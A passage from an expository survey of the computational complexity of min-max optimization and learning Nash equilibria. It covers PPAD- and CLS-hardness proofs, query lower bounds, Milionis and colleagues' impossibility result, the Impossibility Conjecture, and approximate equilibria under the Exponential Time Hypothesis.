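Bernasconi and Castiglioni settled the question in February 2026 by proving PPAD-hardness when each player can choose any point in its own box, whatever the other player chooses. Such proofs usually make one player copy the other. Player 1 minimises the distance between $x$ and $G(y)$, where $G$ is a map whose fixed points are hard to find, and player 2 minimises the distance between $y$ and $x$. At an equilibrium $y = x = G(y)$, so $y$ is a fixed point of $G$.

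In a zero-sum game, if player 2 gains by moving closer to player 1, player 1 gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore use the distance between the players to encode information, instead of trying to hold them together. They start from Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-complete problem about a network of logic gates. The task is to assign each node 0, 1 or an undefined value so that every gate is satisfied. For each node $q$, the players have numbers $x^q$ and $y^q$. The node counts as 1 if the numbers are far apart and as 0 if they are close.

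A gate sets its output through a term $s(x^q + y^q)$ added to $f$, where $s$ is the output value its inputs require. If $s = 1$, player 1 pushes $x^q$ down to 0 and player 2 pushes $y^q$ up to 1, which gives the largest possible gap between them. If $s = 0$, the term has no effect.

The gap at $q$ also feeds into later gates, which adds a disturbance that acts like $\Delta(x^q - y^q)^2$. On its own, this term makes one player follow the other to the same edge, which closes the gap. That is the right outcome when $s = 0$, but when $s = 1$ the term can overpower the gate. With $\Delta = 10$, the players settle at $y^q = 1$ and $x^q = 0.95$, so a node that should be 1 looks like 0.

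The solution is to give each node many copies of its pair of numbers and to add a term $M_i(x_i^q - y_i^q)^2$ to copy $i$, with the $M_i$ spaced evenly from a negative value to a positive one. Each $M_i$ is a guess at $-\Delta$. If $\Delta = 10$, the copy with $M_i = -10$ has no disturbance, and its gap is 1. The gap falls to 1/2 when the guess is off by 1 and to 1/4 when off by 2.

### Hiding the unwanted solutions

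This works only if $\Delta$ lies within the range of the guesses. The disturbance at a node grows with the size of the terms at the gates that read it, and a sum like $x + y$ over all copies grows in proportion to the number of copies. Bernasconi and Castiglioni replaced this sum with $\sum_i G_i(x,y)(y_i - x_i)$, which multiplies each $G_i$ by the gap $y_i - x_i$. Because the gaps shrink like $1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/6$ as the guesses get worse, their total grows only like the logarithm of the number of copies, and so does the disturbance. The range of guesses can easily grow faster than that.

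The new term creates another problem. It is zero whenever $x$ and $y$ agree, and Brouwer's theorem implies that any term with this property has a stationary point where they agree. The players could stop there, leaving a node at 0 when its gate requires 1.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni could not remove these unwanted solutions, so they made them hard to find. They built the term from $\langle F(x), x - y \rangle$, the function in the earlier proof, with a linear $F$. A stationary point where $x$ and $y$ nearly agree then solves the PPAD-hard problem encoded in $F$, without any rule that keeps the players together. Every approximate stationary point of the whole game therefore solves either the circuit or the problem encoded in $F$. Both come from the same End-of-the-Line instance, so either solution gives an endpoint.

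### Counting gradients

This theorem rules nothing out if P = PPAD. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, May 2026) proves a lower bound that holds whether or not P = PPAD. Any algorithm that learns about $f$ only by querying its value and gradient at points it chooses needs a number of queries exponential in $d$ for some functions. This is true even if $\varepsilon$ shrinks only like a power of $1/d$ and the algorithm can do unlimited computation between queries.

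The February proof did not give this result because Pure-Circuit describes the whole network in advance, so the algorithm has nothing to query. The new proof adds a gate whose output the algorithm can learn only by querying it. The bound then follows from a 1989 theorem on the number of queries needed to find a Brouwer fixed point.

Gradient play, the extragradient method and the optimistic step are all algorithms of this type, with or without memory. The type also includes any method used by a central planner who can see both players' gradients anywhere in the box. The limit therefore differs from Hart and Mas-Colell's, which arises because players don't know each other's costs.

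| Smooth problem | Queries that known methods or bounds require |
|---|---|
| One player | Order $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Zero-sum, $f$ convex in $x$ and concave in $y$ | Polynomial in $d$ and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Zero-sum, $f$ concave in $y$ only | Polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Zero-sum, neither | Exponential in $d$ or $1/\varepsilon$ |

### Simple functions and few variables

In June 2026, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* that the problem is PPAD-hard even for simple functions: quadratic polynomials in which no variable is squared and each variable appears in at most three terms.

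If the actions had no limits, a stationary point of such a function would solve a system of linear equations, and a computer could find it quickly. The limits make the problem difficult because each number can be 0, 1 or in between. Once the players know which applies to each number, linear equations and inequalities determine the rest. With 100 numbers in total, there are $3^{100}$, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$, cases. Monotone games avoid this search because methods such as extragradient, with small enough steps, bring the players closer to equilibrium in every round.

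The result also applies to zero-sum games between two teams, if each variable is treated as the probability that a different team member takes one of two actions. No variable is squared, so each member's cost is linear in its own probability, and the stationary points are exactly the Nash equilibria. Approximate equilibria are therefore PPAD-hard to find in these games, even when the members interact only in pairs. By contrast, a network zero-sum game, in which every pair of neighbours has opposed costs, is monotone.

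*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, October 2026) studied the smallest case, where each player chooses a single number between 0 and 1. A search over a fine grid finds an approximate stationary point using polynomially many queries in $1/\varepsilon$, so the question is how the number of queries grows with the number of correct digits. A single player can halve the interval with each gradient evaluation and reach an accuracy of $10^{-10}$ after about 34 evaluations. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that with two players any deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ queries in the worst case, or about 100,000 at the same accuracy.

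They also proved that the problem is CLS-hard. CLS contains the problems that are in both PPAD and PLS, the class of local search problems, where every move improves some score. Finding a stationary point for one player to high accuracy is CLS-complete, because gradient descent both searches for a fixed point and steadily lowers an objective. CLS-hardness is weaker evidence of intractability than PPAD-hardness, since a polynomial-time algorithm for CLS might not solve all of PPAD.

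### From computing an equilibrium to learning one

The hardness results apply to players as well as computers if each player needs only polynomial time per round and play reaches equilibrium within polynomially many rounds, because the players together are then a polynomial-time algorithm. Economists sometimes reply that players will reach an equilibrium eventually, whatever computers can do. Play might take exponentially many rounds, so the hardness results leave open whether some rule always reaches equilibrium eventually.

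Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, proved that, in a strict sense, none does. They allowed any continuous, deterministic and memoryless rule and, unlike Hart and Mas-Colell, let it use every player's costs. Their example is a matrix game with three actions per player. Each entry gives the row player's cost, then the column player's.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
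|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | $-1, -1$ | $0, 1$ | $1, -1$ |
| Row 2 | $1, 0$ | $0, 0$ | $1, 0$ |
| Row 3 | $-1, 1$ | $0, 1$ | $2, 2$ |

The game has six pure equilibria. Written as (row, column), they are (1,1), (1,3), (2,3), (2,2), (3,2) and (3,1). Each differs from the next in only one player's action. That player gets the same payoff from either action, and every mix of the two is also an equilibrium. The last connects to the first in the same way, so the equilibria form a closed loop.

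The set of all joint strategies is a solid four-dimensional shape without holes. If every starting point flowed to the loop and stayed there, the flow would shrink the whole shape onto the loop, which is impossible for the same reason that a disk cannot be shrunk onto its rim without tearing. Some starting points therefore do not settle on the loop.

### What counts as convergence

The theorem depends on a demanding definition. Milionis and colleagues require the Nash equilibria to be exactly the points to which play could return if someone added arbitrarily small nudges to the players' path. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that a simple rule meets a weaker standard in every game. The rule picks one equilibrium in advance and moves the players straight towards it from wherever they are.

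In the game above, this rule fails the strict test even if it slows to a stop at every equilibrium. Small nudges can carry the players along the loop from the chosen equilibrium to another one and then push them off it. The rule then takes them back across the middle, through points that are not equilibria, and this can repeat forever.

That can't happen in a nondegenerate game. The loop exists only because of exact ties between costs, which almost all games lack. Equilibria in nondegenerate games are isolated points, so small nudges can't carry players from one to another. Milionis and colleagues proved that the straight-line rule passes the strict test in these games. But the rule requires an equilibrium to be known before play begins, and finding one is PPAD-complete.

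They also extended the impossibility to approximate equilibria, and this version covers a set of games with positive measure, including small perturbations of the example. In those games, the approximate equilibria form a thickened loop, and no rule covered by the theorem can have exactly that loop as its resting region. Players can still reach an approximate equilibrium in the nondegenerate games among them, because the straight-line rule leads to an exact one. The theorem doesn't cover rules with randomness or memory.

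### The Impossibility Conjecture

For nondegenerate games, the obstacle appears to be computation. Biggar and colleagues call a rule locally tractable if the players can compute each step in polynomial time. Gradient play is locally tractable but doesn't always converge, while the straight-line rule converges but is not known to be locally tractable. Their Impossibility Conjecture is that no locally tractable rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game unless P = PPAD, even if the rule can take exponentially many steps.

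They proved the conjecture for the straight-line rule. One step gives a direction, and the chosen equilibrium lies somewhere along it. In a two-player game, the equilibrium conditions along a line become quadratic inequalities in one unknown, which a computer can solve quickly. If one step were also quick to compute, a computer could therefore find the equilibrium quickly.

A second result concerns progress measures, such as the potential in a potential game. Biggar and colleagues proved that if a rule that converges in all games were locally tractable and had a progress measure equally easy to compute, then PPAD would equal CLS. Theorists generally believe the two classes differ.

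Without an easy progress measure, the conjecture is open, and it may stay open. The usual proof would query the hypothetical rule at polynomially many points and compute an equilibrium from the answers. Biggar and colleagues showed that such a proof can't succeed, because an adversary can answer every query with an exponentially small step in an easily computed direction, which gives no new information, and can still describe a convergent rule afterwards that fits all the answers.

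### Approximate equilibria and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Players may accept an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a fixed error $\varepsilon$, such as 1% of the payoff range, by deviating. In two-player matrix games with $n$ actions each, this is easier to find than an exact equilibrium. There is always an approximate equilibrium in which each player mixes over about $(\log n)/\varepsilon^2$ actions, so an algorithm can try all such mixes in time $n^{O((\log n)/\varepsilon^2)}$. For fixed $\varepsilon$, this time is quasipolynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of $n$ but far slower than an exponential. The smallest error known to be achievable in polynomial time is about 0.31 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

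To show that the gap is real, theorists assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, under which solving End-of-the-Line with circuits of size $n$ takes time $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$. The tilde allows the exponent to be smaller than $n$ by a factor of a power of $\log n$.

- Rubinstein (2017), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, describes a 2016 proof that, under this assumption, some fixed error requires time $n^{\log^{1-o(1)} n}$.
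- Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, extended the quasipolynomial bound to every fixed error below 1, if the game has enough players.
- Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, showed that trying all mixes is nearly the best method when the error shrinks as the game grows.

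Golowich's proof also assumes the PCP for PPAD conjecture, under which it is hard to approximately satisfy even most of a circuit's gates. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has announced a proof of the conjecture, but still treats it as an assumption. If that proof is correct, Golowich's bound needs only the hypothesis about time.

The original Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. It says that the time must grow exponentially with the number of variables $n$. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms that, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report, run in time

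$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The saving carries over to End-of-the-Line, because a computer can check a proposed endpoint quickly. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) proves a similar speed-up for every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. But the hypothesis for PPAD already permits a saving of a power of $\log n$ in the exponent, and the new algorithms save less than that. Deng and colleagues point out that the algorithms therefore don't directly contradict the hypothesis.

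*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) states the assumption as $2^{\Omega(n)}$, without the allowance for logarithms, and the new algorithms refute that version. The paper's conclusions rely only on Rubinstein's bound, which follows from the weaker version that allows for logarithms.

The hypothesis for PPAD is now less secure, since it would fail if someone improved the 3-SAT algorithms enough to replace $n$ in the exponent by $n^{0.99}$. Brunner and colleagues consider it plausible that no such algorithm exists. The current saving is negligible in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of Anthropic's type gain nothing on general formulas with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables.

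The PPAD-hardness results don't depend on either hypothesis. They need only P to differ from PPAD, which a slightly faster exponential algorithm wouldn't disprove. The query bounds need no assumption. Rubinstein also proved one for games with $n$ players, where reaching some fixed error requires exponentially many queries to the payoff table, even if a small fraction of the players may act arbitrarily. A round of payoff-only play reveals the players' payoffs at one combination of actions, so players who start with no knowledge of the game would need exponentially many rounds in the worst case.

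### Hard games and typical games

These are all worst-case bounds, so they show that every algorithm fails on some games, not that it fails on most. The games in the proofs encode circuits or fixed-point problems, and the theorems don't show that a market or a pair of competing neural networks contains anything similar. Bernasconi and Castiglioni suggest that hardness helps explain why adversarial training so often fails. That is plausible, but cycling and badly chosen step sizes can also cause such failures in games that are easy to solve.

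The bounds don't apply to monotone games, potential games and other classes with known convergence guarantees. Players who start near an attracting equilibrium can still converge at a geometric rate. A method may also reach a stationary point quickly on most games in a family even though it fails to do so on a rare member.

The evidence about typical games is mostly numerical. Mazumdar and colleagues sampled linear-quadratic games and found that some of the equilibria repelled gradient play, and Milionis and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that chaotic learning is common. Those experiments tested particular learning rules, so they don't show that a better rule would also have failed. A theorem about typical games would have to specify the distribution from which games are drawn, and the result could differ between random payoff tables and the costs that arise in engineering.
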